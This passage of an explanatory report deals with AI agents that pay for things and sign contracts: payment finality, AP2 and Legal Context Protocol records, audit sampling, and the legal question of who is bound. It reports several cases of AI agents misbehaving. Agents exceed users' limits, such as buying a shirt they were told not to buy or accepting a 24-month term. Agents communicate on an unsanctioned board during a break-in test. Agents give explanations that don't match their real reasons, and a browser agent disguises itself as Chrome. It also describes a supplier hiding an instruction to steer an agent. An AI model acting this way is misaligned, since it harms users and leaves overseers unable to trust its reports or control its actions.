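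### Fixed code or the power to intervene

Completed blockchain payments are normally final. In March 2025, Bybit's chief executive reported that 3% of the exchange's stolen money had been frozen and 20% had become untraceable, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). A larger share was frozen in the Binance case because companies that issue stablecoins can block their own tokens. By Donnelly's count, $2.84 billion was frozen within about a day, but the attacker held another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

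Binance later obtained a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, as DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports. Such an order helps only where a person or company can carry it out.

The DAO's contract had no built-in way to correct it, so Ethereum's users had to change the blockchain itself. In July 2016 they adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to an account from which the fund's members could reclaim it. Many users objected that this violated the basic principles of a blockchain, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Few disputes over ordinary contracts will get enough attention to prompt such a change.

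Balancer's pools show the value of being able to pause a contract. ForkLog reports that the worst losses were in pools whose protective period had expired, while a monitoring system automatically suspended newer pools before attackers could empty them. AMBCrypto reports that Berachain, one of the smaller blockchains affected, changed its software and recovered $12.8 million.

But anyone who can stop a theft can usually interfere with honest payments too. After the KelpDAO theft, some of the stolen money was on the Arbitrum blockchain, where an elected Security Council can make emergency changes. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council briefly altered a central contract, moved about 30,766 ether out of the thief's account without the thief's signature, and then restored the original code. Most replies in Arbitrum's forum welcomed this. Several also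 pointed out that the council could do the same to any account and had published no rules on when it would.

Arbitrum's members voted 90.96% in favor of releasing the recovered money to a fund for the victims. But a US court had already restricted the transfer because people with old judgments against North Korea also claimed the money, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The court later allowed the transfer but left open who owns the money, according to index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*.

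Parties to an agreement between two agents can make the power to intervene much narrower. One key could pause payments for up to 14 days but not redirect them, and any change to the code could require both sides' signatures. The contract should also suspend late fees during a pause, or the pause could put the user in breach. If the supplier alone can replace the code, a proof about the current version protects the user only until the supplier replaces it. Even MandateLock, which nobody can change, has this weakness, because the company behind USDC can upgrade the token contract.

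### Which lessons apply to cards and bank payments

Most agents will probably pay for broadband with a card, and the card's issuer, usually the user's bank, has to approve each payment. With a card token made for one purchase, the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves, as You and colleagues note. The issuer can also refuse a payment that looks fraudulent. A stranger who obtains the token's details can therefore do less with them than with an x402 signature, and contracts like MandateLock are unnecessary.

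Irreversibility is also less of a problem with card payments, since cardholders can dispute a charge and may get the money back. Disputes have time limits, and the outcome depends on the card scheme's rules. Instant bank transfers are often much harder to recall. A refund also does not cancel the contract, so if the agent accepted nine months at €42 a month and the bank returns one payment, the supplier may still claim that €42. Nor does a refund recover browsing data that the supplier has already sold.

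The Bybit lesson applies in full, because the $80 mandate for a $50 camera had a valid signature and an issuer would have had no reason to refuse the payment. The Balancer lesson applies to any proof about a contract template, whatever the payment method. Independent data is also still needed, because a card issuer cannot measure the speed of a broadband line either.

Part of the authority gap also remains, because an issuer that sees only the merchant, amount and date can't detect a 24-month minimum term.

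Reversible payments also move some of the risk to the supplier, which can deliver the service and then lose the money in a dispute. The Airlock's escrow spared the travel agency that risk. If the family had paid by card and disputed the charge, the agency would have needed evidence of what the two agents agreed to and what it delivered.

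## Keeping records and auditing agreements

Anyone who disputes a charge or a clause needs records from the time of the deal. An article on the technology site Stuff describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the instruction.

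The retailer may have relied on an old permission. Many websites let an agent in with an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and that token can still permit a purchase today. The agent's provider keeps the limits on today's task, and the retailer can't see them.

### What to keep, and who should keep it

For an agreement like the broadband contract, these records cover most disputes:

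| Record | Who should hold it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, with its version and signing time | User, agent's provider, supplier (only the parts it checked) | Which limits applied on the day |
| What the user saw when approving the mandate | Operator of the approval screen, user | Whether the user knew what they were signing |
| Offers and messages | Both sides | Whether the supplier promised something that the final text leaves out |
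| Final terms, with every document they refer to | Both sides | What the agents agreed, and which tariff applies |
| Check results, with the version of the checking program | Whoever ran the check, user | Whether the check was faulty or somebody ignored it |
| Agent's identity, software version and instructions | Agent's provider | Whether this agent acted for this user, and which other deals the same fault affects |
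| Approvals and revocations, with times | User, agent's provider, supplier | Whether the agent still had permission when it accepted |

Nobody should hold the only copy of a record that could decide a dispute they might lose. Most households won't keep these records themselves, so the agent's provider would have to store them and let the user download a copy.

It is easy to forget to keep a copy of the approval screen. In the camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues staged, only the screen showed the misleading reason for the $80 limit. An auditor without a copy of it would find a valid mandate and no sign of a problem. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, advises companies that the record has to establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and that a ticked box or a voice prompt is not enough.

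Approvals also need protection from later changes. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, points out that a human approval is typically a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database the tool's operator can alter.

Recorded times matter most when the user changes their mind. Suppose the user revokes the agent's mandate at 10:00, the agent accepts a contract at 10:02, and the supplier learns of the revocation at 10:05. A court would want all three times, but the two sides' clocks may differ by more than two minutes. An outside timestamping service can solve this by signing the hash of each record together with the time.

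### Checking AP2 records in a dispute

Even if every record is genuine, the problem of the shirt remains unless the records are linked. AP2 links them with hashes. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, and each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate.

Suppose the supplier claims that the broadband user owes 24 months, and the user remembers 12. AP2 requires the following checks in a dispute:

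1. Verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done, including the signatures and every limit in the open mandate.
2. Recompute the hash of the checkout from its text. If the supplier has changed 12 to 24 since the sale, the hash no longer matches.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate against the same checkout hash, which shows that the payment was for this contract and no other.
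5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

If all five checks succeed, AP2 treats the contents as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This slightly overstates the evidence about the user, because the hashes show only what the user's key or the agent's key signed. The camera purchase would pass all five checks. The checks also can't add a limit that the mandate lacked, such as one on the minimum term.

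Merchants and wallets must also issue a signed receipt when they refuse a mandate, stating the reason. A series of these receipts may show an auditor that an agent has repeatedly tried to exceed its limits.

The agent or the merchant can supply the checkout records, and the agent, wallet, card network or payment processor can supply the payment records. AP2 doesn't specify how long any of them must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them. If the agent's provider goes out of business, a user who didn't save the contract has to get it from the merchant they are in a dispute with.

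The article in Stuff proposes a link that would also cover searches, messages and other steps outside the payment. Each task would get a random reference number, which every company involved would store with its own records. The number alone would not authorize anything. The agent's provider would sign a record tying the number to the user's limits for that task, and the retailer would check the purchase against that record. In the shirt example, the retailer would see "no purchase" in the record and refuse the order.

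### The Legal Context Protocol

AP2 leaves it to the merchant what the checkout contains. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) deals with the legal terms themselves. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private arbitration, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched it on 24 June 2026. A service that adopts LCP puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file tells agents where to find the terms, and it can add further information at four levels:

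| Level | What the service adds | What a later reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address of the terms | Where the terms were |
| 2 | Hash of the terms | Exactly which text was on offer |
| 3 | A requirement that the buyer sign the hash | That the buyer's key accepted that text |
| 4 | Dispute method, jurisdiction, returns and contacts | Where to take a complaint |

At level 2, the agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the hash the seller quoted for the deal. If they match, the agent can pay. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the text, which is essential because the text can't be recreated from the hash. Either side can later use the hash to show which text applied without relying on the other's files, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

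Saving a copy is especially important for bespoke terms, which a supplier won't publish on its website. The Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, part of a pre-launch draft, recommends sharing such terms through a private link that expires within minutes, so an agent that accepts the contract without saving it may find nothing at the link an hour later. The same document requires that any text a person reviews match, byte for byte, the text whose hash the agent signs. Otherwise, an agent could show the user a friendly summary and sign something else.

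LCP records the deal and leaves it to the buyer to decide when a person must approve. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a worked example, a company lets its agent sign commitments of less than $10,000. The agent negotiates an annual commitment of $25,000, so the company's policy program stops it until an employee has reviewed the terms. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests asking a person about

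- any commitment above a set amount,
- the first deal with a counterparty,
- an unfamiliar jurisdiction or arbitration body, and
- anything that the agent itself marks as unusual.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that LCP halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, while the AAA describes it as "not a checkpoint in the transaction". The AAA's description is more accurate, because the buyer's own program halts the purchase. These halts are only suggested, and a buyer that sets no policy doesn't get them. A household that used the suggested defaults would have to approve nearly every broadband contract, since it is usually the household's first deal with that supplier.

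LCP would help with the broadband user's arbitration clause. At level 4 the clause appears in its own field, so a program can find it and ask the user about it. But if the supplier leaves the field empty and puts the clause in the prose, somebody still has to read the prose to find it.

It is unclear who uses LCP. The AAA names Google, IBM, Circle, UiPath, Wayfair and several blockchain organisations as founding contributors, which means they support the standard but not necessarily that their agents or shops use it. The research firm Four Pillars points out that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which control major payment protocols for agents, are missing from the list and could add similar features to their own systems. Four Pillars discloses that it may hold investments in projects it covers. Publishing the file costs almost nothing, but sellers don't have to do it, and it helps only if there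 is a dispute, which is rare.

### A US bill on "custodial user agents"

A June 2026 draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would make some records compulsory. It defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, and it requires the authorisation to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable.

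Such an agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and hand them over on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. No contract or consent form could waive this duty. The agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for matters such as auditable records and revocation.

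A large online platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Many broadband suppliers are smaller than that, so an agent that dealt only with them would fall outside the draft's definition. According to the article in Stuff, the bill also wouldn't expressly require the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider to link their records. So even if the agent's log were complete and accurate, the user might not be able to connect it to the charge.

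Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's record of that day lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

NIST has also started work on how agents can prove their authority and keep verifiable records. Its February 2026 draft paper begins with agents inside a single organisation and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so it would not yet cover two agents from different companies negotiating a contract.

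### How to audit a company's agreements

A user can check one broadband contract by hand. A company with thousands of supplier contracts needs an auditor, who might proceed as follows:

1. Obtain a list of agreements from a source that the agents don't control, such as bank payments or suppliers' invoices, and compare it with the agents' log.
2. Check the hashes and signatures on every record.
3. Rerun every containment check with a separate copy of the checking program and the mandate that was in force when the agent accepted.
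4. Compare the prose of a sample of agreements with their data.
5. Ask the people who set the limits whether they meant to permit the agreements in the sample.
6. Examine the exceptions, such as failed checks, timeouts, limits that someone raised shortly before a deal, and approvals that took two seconds.

A program can match the lists, check the signatures and rerun the checks for every agreement, so sampling is unnecessary at those stages. If a rerun gives a different result from the stored one, either the program was faulty or somebody changed the text.

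A person has to read the prose and question the managers, which takes time. These steps can reveal errors that the rerun repeats, such as a price that is fixed at €34 in the data but can follow the tariff in the prose.

### Where the number 299 comes from

Suppose a proportion p of all agreements contains a breach, and the auditor picks n agreements at random. The chance that the sample contains no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 299, that gives

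0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If the breach rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 agreements would have less than a 5% chance of containing no breaches. An auditor who finds no breach in 299 agreements can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 298 is slightly too small, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is about 0.05004.

| Breach rate to rule out | Agreements needed, with no breach among them |
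|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A rate below 1% may still be too high. In a company with 100,000 agreements, it would allow almost 1,000 breaches.

If the auditor finds one breach, a sample of 299 agreements is no longer enough. An auditor who decides in advance to tolerate one breach needs a sample of 473. Starting with 299 and extending the sample to 473 only if a breach turns up gives the company two chances to pass. A company with a true breach rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

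The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor misses one in five, a breach rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the auditor must check 373 agreements without finding a breach to rule it out.

The auditor must draw the sample at random from all the agreements the company wants to make a claim about. If 299 contracts from one week all use the same supplier's template, they are closer to one observation than to 299. A clean sample is also evidence only about the agents that made those deals, so the auditor has to start again after the provider replaces the language model. This is another reason to record the software version.

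### Fraud and rare large contracts

Random sampling works badly against someone trying to avoid detection. Suppose a supplier has found a phrase that makes the company's agents accept a hidden fee, and uses it in five of 10,000 contracts. A random sample of 299 contracts has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five, so the auditor will probably report, correctly, that the breach rate is below 1%. The auditor can't predict from that sample whether the supplier will use the phrase in every contract the next month.

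Large contracts cause a similar problem. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 contracts are worth €500 each and the other ten are worth €1 million each. Those ten account for two-thirds of the money, but a random sample of 299 has about a 74% chance of missing all of them.

The auditor should read all ten, and do the same for other groups where a breach is more likely or more costly, such as first deals with a new supplier, contracts with unusual free text, and deals just below the amount that needs approval. Five orders of €9,900 from one supplier in a week may be a single order that someone split to avoid a €10,000 threshold.

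The auditor must exclude these targeted agreements from the breach rate, because they aren't typical of the rest. The auditor should also draw the random sample only after the company has committed to a final version of its records, for instance by giving the auditor their hashes. Otherwise, staff who learn which agreements the auditor will read can alter those files first.

### Full records and privacy

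A complete record of a negotiation contains a lot that the user would rather not share. The broadband agent's messages might mention when the user plans to move house, what they can afford and which suppliers turned them down. The supplier may also want to hide its discounts from competitors.

Selective disclosure means revealing some entries of a signed document while proving that they belong to it. AP2's mandates use a format for this called SD-JWT. Before anyone signs, a program adds a long random number to each entry that might need to stay hidden and hashes the two together, and the signature covers these hashes. To reveal the €40 limit, the user's side hands over that entry with its random number, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it matches a signed one. Without the random number, anyone could guess a hidden limit by hashing all 4,001 amounts from €20.00 to €60.00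 and seeing which one matched.

AP2 takes a similar precaution with the contract. Payment firms may see only its hash, so the merchant's signature must contain some randomness too. Otherwise, a firm could work out the contract by hashing all the likely ones.

In a dispute about the minimum term, an arbitrator could see only the term in the contract and the limit in the mandate. But whoever discloses the records chooses what to reveal. A user could show the entry that forbids arbitration without consent and hide the later entry that gave consent, so the other side needs a way to request hidden entries through the arbitrator. An auditor who has to vouch for all the agreements needs to see every record, under a duty of confidentiality.

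Companies can use a reference number to follow one user from shop to shop, even if the number has no name in it. The article in Stuff recommends that each number be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

Deleting records protects privacy but destroys evidence. A user who has the agent delete its messages, as the draft US bill would allow, may later be unable to prove that the supplier promised free installation. A sensible compromise might be to keep the mandate, final terms and receipts until the legal time limit for claims has passed, and delete the messages sooner unless a dispute has begun. If the provider keeps the hash of the deleted messages, it can still confirm whether a copy from the supplier is genuine.

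### Why an untampered log can be incomplete

Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Anyone who changes or removes an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. Cutting off the last entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the operator should regularly send the newest hash to an outsider.

None of this helps with events that never entered the log. An agent might settle a point over a channel that nobody records, such as a phone call. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. More than 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A log of only the approved channels would have missed those exchanges, even if nobody had altered it.

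The log is harder to bypass if a gateway outside the agent writes it. The gateway records each attempt before it runs the action and the outcome afterwards, so an attempt with no recorded outcome reveals a gap. The gateway records only the actions that pass through it, so the auditor still needs other people's records. If suppliers' invoices show 1,012 contracts and the log contains 1,000, at least 12 are missing from the log and the auditor needs to trace them. A contract that bypassed the gateway and has not yet led to an invoice or payment could be missing from both the log and the suppliers' records.

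### Asking the agent why it agreed

If an auditor asks an agent why it accepted a clause, the agent will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer need not match what caused the decision. A language model produces it in the same way as any other text. Wang and colleagues found that models also misreport simpler things, such as solver results. The agent in Anthropic's market that blamed a slow reply on moving house gave a reason that can't have been true.

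An explanation can still help the auditor decide where to look. If the agent reports that it accepted a 24-month term because the user wanted a low price, the auditor can check whether the user's instructions say so. The auditor can also rerun the same version of the agent with the same messages, then remove one message and see whether the decision changes. This takes several runs because the same model can decide differently each time. Rerunning the agent is possible only if the provider has kept the model version, the instructions and everything the agent read, so those records are more useful to an auditor than a stored explanation.

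## Deciding whether the user is bound when the agent exceeded its limits

Suppose the broadband user's agent accepts a 24-month contract at €38 a month, although the mandate allows at most 12. The contract commits the user to €912 instead of €456. Good records can prove that the agent broke the mandate, but that doesn't release the user, because the supplier never agreed to the user's limits and may not have known about them.

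A court might work through these questions:

| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| Did the agents form a contract? | If not, neither side can enforce its terms |
| Whose act was the acceptance? | If it was not the user's, the contract does not bind the user |
| Did the user authorise the deal? | If so, it binds the user |
| Could the supplier reasonably rely on the agent? | If so, the deal usually binds the user despite the limit |
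| Did the user accept the deal afterwards? | If so, it binds the user even without earlier authority |
| Who bears the loss? | The user, the supplier or possibly the agent's provider |

No statute prescribes this order, and a court may go straight to the question the parties dispute.

### Contracts that no human has read

The user is unlikely to win on the first question. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's version of the rule. New York is the only state that has not adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A machine can't intend to make a contract, but under the official comment to UETA, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use it.

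Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. If the two agents accepted different texts, for example, there may be no contract. Under UETA, a supplier that prevents the customer from saving or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against the customer. A supplier whose link to the terms expires within minutes should therefore make sure the customer's agent can save them.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010). A contract may not be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an agent's actions are attributable to someone, so a court has to look to other law.

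### Whose act it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a party may prove this in any way, including with evidence from a security procedure. According to the section's comment, the actions of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. The comment gives the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods "within particular parameters". Because that program stays within its limits, the example doesn't settle whether a user is bound when an agent exceeds them.

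The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting has more detailed rules. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 as a text that countries can copy into their own law, and published it with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing actions, such as counting only messages signed with a certain key as the user's. Without such a procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide lists factors that may identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action.

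The broadband user deployed the agent and benefits from the contract, so most of the factors favor attributing the agent's actions to that user, even though the agent's provider controls much of how it works. The result is less clear for the user who told an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. That user can argue that they used the agent to search, so a purchase was not an action "for that purpose". The retailer can reply that under article 7 an unexpected outcome isn't enough by itself to deny attribution.

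The guide describes attribution as a preliminary step that connects the output to a person instead of to the machine. Attribution doesn't decide whether the user has to pay, and the guide leaves liability and agency law to each country.

The Model Law has legal force only in countries that have enacted it. The 2025 guide names no country that has, although it reports that more than 90 have enacted UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce. A party who wants to rely on the new rules must first check that the law governing the contract includes them.

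### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Agency law developed for human agents. Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager not to sign orders over €10,000, and the manager signs one for €15,000.

The manager had no actual authority, because he knew the company didn't want him to sign. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct. It also covers ordinary steps the task requires, even if the principal never mentioned them.

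The company may still have to pay for the order if the manager had apparent authority, which means that something the company did led the supplier to reasonably believe he was allowed to sign. If the company gave him his title and paid for several earlier orders of the same size, the supplier could reasonably believe this. The manager's own assurance isn't enough. The company can remove his apparent authority by telling the supplier about his limit, but not by telling only him.

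Ratification means accepting an unauthorised deal after it is made. The company could ratify the order by confirming it in writing, or by keeping and using the goods once it knows the facts. The order then binds the company as if the manager had had authority from the start. The company must accept or reject the deal as a whole, so it can't keep a bulk discount and return half the goods.

For a software agent, a court could replace the agent's reasonable belief with what a sensible person would believe after reading the same instructions. "At most 12 months" clearly rules out a 24-month contract, but "Don't tie me in for years" leaves room to argue about an 18-month one. An arbitration clause that the instructions don't mention could fall within the agent's actual authority if such clauses are a normal part of buying broadband, even if this user would have objected.

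### Whether software can be an agent in law

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules apply to software. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, a computer program can't be an agent because it is only an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. UETA's comment and UNCITRAL's guide also treat automated systems as tools.

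Treating software as a tool stops companies from blaming their computers. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so on a strict view the 12-month limit makes no difference, and the user is in the same position as someone who pressed the wrong button. UETA's drafters assumed in their comment that a program works within preset instructions, but they allowed courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" differently if programs learn to act autonomously.

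Other lawyers would apply agency law by analogy because, like the purchasing manager, a language-model agent makes choices within limits. This would make the user's limits legally relevant. However, a human agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued. In US law, an agent who claims authority it doesn't have is usually liable to the other side for the resulting loss. Software has no money to pay for that loss, so if the 24-month contract doesn't bind the user, the supplier has nobody to claim from, except perhaps the company that provides the agent.

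A court could also treat that company as the user's agent and the software as the company's tool. The company can owe duties and pay damages. But it must have agreed to act for the user, and its terms of service may state that it only supplies software.

Agency law and the tool theory often lead to the same result. If the supplier knew about the 12-month limit, the user has a good defence under either theory. Under agency law the agent had no apparent authority, and under the tool theory the user can invoke the law of mistake, which often releases a party from a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the error. If the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit, the user will usually be bound under both theories.

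The theories differ more on who has to prove what. A supplier that relies on an agent's authority normally has to prove it, while a user who wants to get out of a contract because of a mistake has to prove the mistake. So if the evidence is poor, the user is better off under agency law.

### Errors under UETA

Section 10 of UETA has special rules for changes and errors in electronic messages. They do little for the broadband user.

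One rule lets an individual escape a contract after making a mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent. It applies only if the agent gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the individual reports the error promptly, returns anything received and has not benefited from it. Someone who orders broadband directly from the supplier's chatbot and types 24 instead of 12 could use this rule if the chatbot showed no confirmation screen.

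The same person loses this protection by sending an agent, because the rule covers errors that people make and the comment treats an electronic agent's error as a system error. If the user instead mistypes the limit in the mandate as 21 months, the error is human, but it happened while the user was dealing with their own agent, not the supplier's.

Another rule applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, and the procedure would have revealed the error, that side can avoid the effect of the faulty message. A user would have difficulty using this rule against a supplier that skipped a containment check, even if the check counts as such a procedure, because the rule concerns errors in transmission and here the supplier received exactly the 24-month acceptance that the agent sent. Companies that want a skipped check to have consequences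 should specify them in their framework agreement.

For other errors, the general law of mistake applies.

### When a party may not rely on an unexpected action

Article 8 of the Model Law addresses the broadband problem more directly. It is optional, so a country can enact the rest of the Model Law without it. If an automated system's action belongs to one party, the other party can't rely on it when two conditions hold:

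- the first party could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The first condition depends on what a reasonable person in the user's position would have expected. According to the guide, the drafters had in mind outcomes so different that the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Doubling the minimum term probably qualifies, but the earlier offer with a possible price rise probably doesn't. That offer breaks the mandate because it could cost €3.60 more than the user's €480 limit, but few people would call it a fundamentally different contract.

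A supplier could also argue that agents are known to break their limits, so the user should have expected it. Liu's tests of open-weight models give this argument some support. But if courts accepted it, article 8 would protect nobody who uses an unreliable system, even though the guide describes unpredictable AI as the main reason for the article. It seems more sensible to ask whether the user could have expected this particular term.

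The supplier meets the second condition if it knew, or a reasonable supplier would have known, that the user didn't expect the term. The guide also applies article 8 to interference by third parties and to programming errors. A supplier that hid an instruction in its draft to make the agent accept 24 months would find it very hard to deny that it knew.

If both conditions hold, the supplier can lose its claim to the whole contract or to one unexpected term. The article doesn't specify what replaces a term the supplier can't rely on, so a court would have to use ordinary contract law to decide whether the user is bound by the contract without that term or isn't bound at all.

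Parties can agree to exclude article 8. A supplier might therefore add a clause in which the user accepts responsibility for everything the agent does. If the user's agent accepts the clause, the supplier's argument is circular, because an agent without authority to sign the contract can hardly have authority to waive the objection. A clause in a framework agreement that people signed is much stronger.

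### Three cases about automated mistakes

Courts held companies to their computers' actions long before language models existed. In State Farm v Bockhorst (1972), a driver's insurance had lapsed because he hadn't paid. After an accident he paid the premium, and the insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, and that people at the company had made the errors.

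That reasoning fits a language-model agent less well, since no programmer told the broadband agent to accept 24 months. The result may still be right because the person who chose to use the system should bear the risk. UNCITRAL's guide also starts from that principle.

Quoine v B2C2 (2020), in Singapore's Court of Appeal, involved automated trading on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading company B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and few offers remained on the exchange. Quoine's software then closed some customers' positions at the best available price. B2C2's program used an extreme price when it lacked market data, so it sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued and won because Quoine's terms made completed trades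 irreversible.

Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. The majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, because the program only did what he had written. He had included the extreme price as a safeguard, and the court didn't find that he expected only mistaken traders to accept it. One of the five judges disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that the trader would have recognised an obvious error.

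The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic. A developer who builds a supplier's negotiating agent doesn't know what limits a particular customer will set months later, so a test based on the developer's knowledge would nearly always favour the supplier. The dissenting judge's question works better for language-model agents and resembles article 8.

In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the man about C$812, including interest and fees. It also held that he didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of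 the website.

This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned careless misinformation rather than a contract signed by an agent. Both it and Bockhorst held a business to the output of its own system. None of the three cases decided whether a consumer must honour what their personal agent agreed to. A court might be more lenient with a household that rents an agent from a large company than with an airline that chose its own chatbot.

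### The user's permission and the merchant's

An agent that buys from a website may need permission from both the user, who decides what it may buy, and the merchant, who decides whether to deal with agents at all. The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns the merchant's permission.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as the ordinary Chrome browser, although Amazon requires AI agents to act transparently. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity needed Amazon's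 permission even when customers had given theirs.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to rule on how AI agents fit into this law. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court reasoned that it was the customers who accessed Amazon, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court limited its ruling to this kind of access and left other claims open. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

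Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and told customers who tried to use Muse that unauthorised agents violate the conditions those customers had accepted.

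Customers could therefore face action next. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that action against users may be more legally appropriate, since a principal answers for an agent's conduct. Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts but then reversed course.

The ruling doesn't determine whether a purchase binds the user. A supplier can refuse to deal with an agent even if a signed mandate proves that the broadband user allowed it to buy. Equally, a supplier's policy of accepting agents doesn't show whether this user allowed a 24-month contract. The user's permission and the supplier's permission affect each other if an agent pretends to be an ordinary browser, because the supplier then has no reason to look for a mandate and can reasonably believe that the user accepted the contract personally. The disguise may get the agent past a ban,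 but it weakens the user's defence if something goes wrong.

### If the supplier could read the 12-month limit

Suppose the agent identified itself and sent a signed mandate whose maximum-term field was set to 12 months. The supplier's system received the mandate and accepted the 24-month contract anyway.

The agents probably formed a contract on its face, and the acceptance counts as the user's act. But the agent had no actual authority to agree to 24 months. The supplier can't claim apparent authority either, because the mandate, which is the clearest evidence of what the user wanted, contradicts that claim. The user could also rely on the law of mistake or article 8, because the supplier had reason to know that the user didn't expect a 24-month contract. The user would probably win at this stage.

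The user could still be bound by ratifying the contract. If they read a confirmation email that states the 24-month term, don't object and keep using the line for six months, a court could decide that they accepted the deal. If the email went to an inbox that only the agent reads, the supplier would find it harder to prove that the user knew. Automatic payments by the agent are also weak evidence of the user's consent. The user's safest course is to object in writing as soon as they discover the problem and to stop using the line once a replacement is available.

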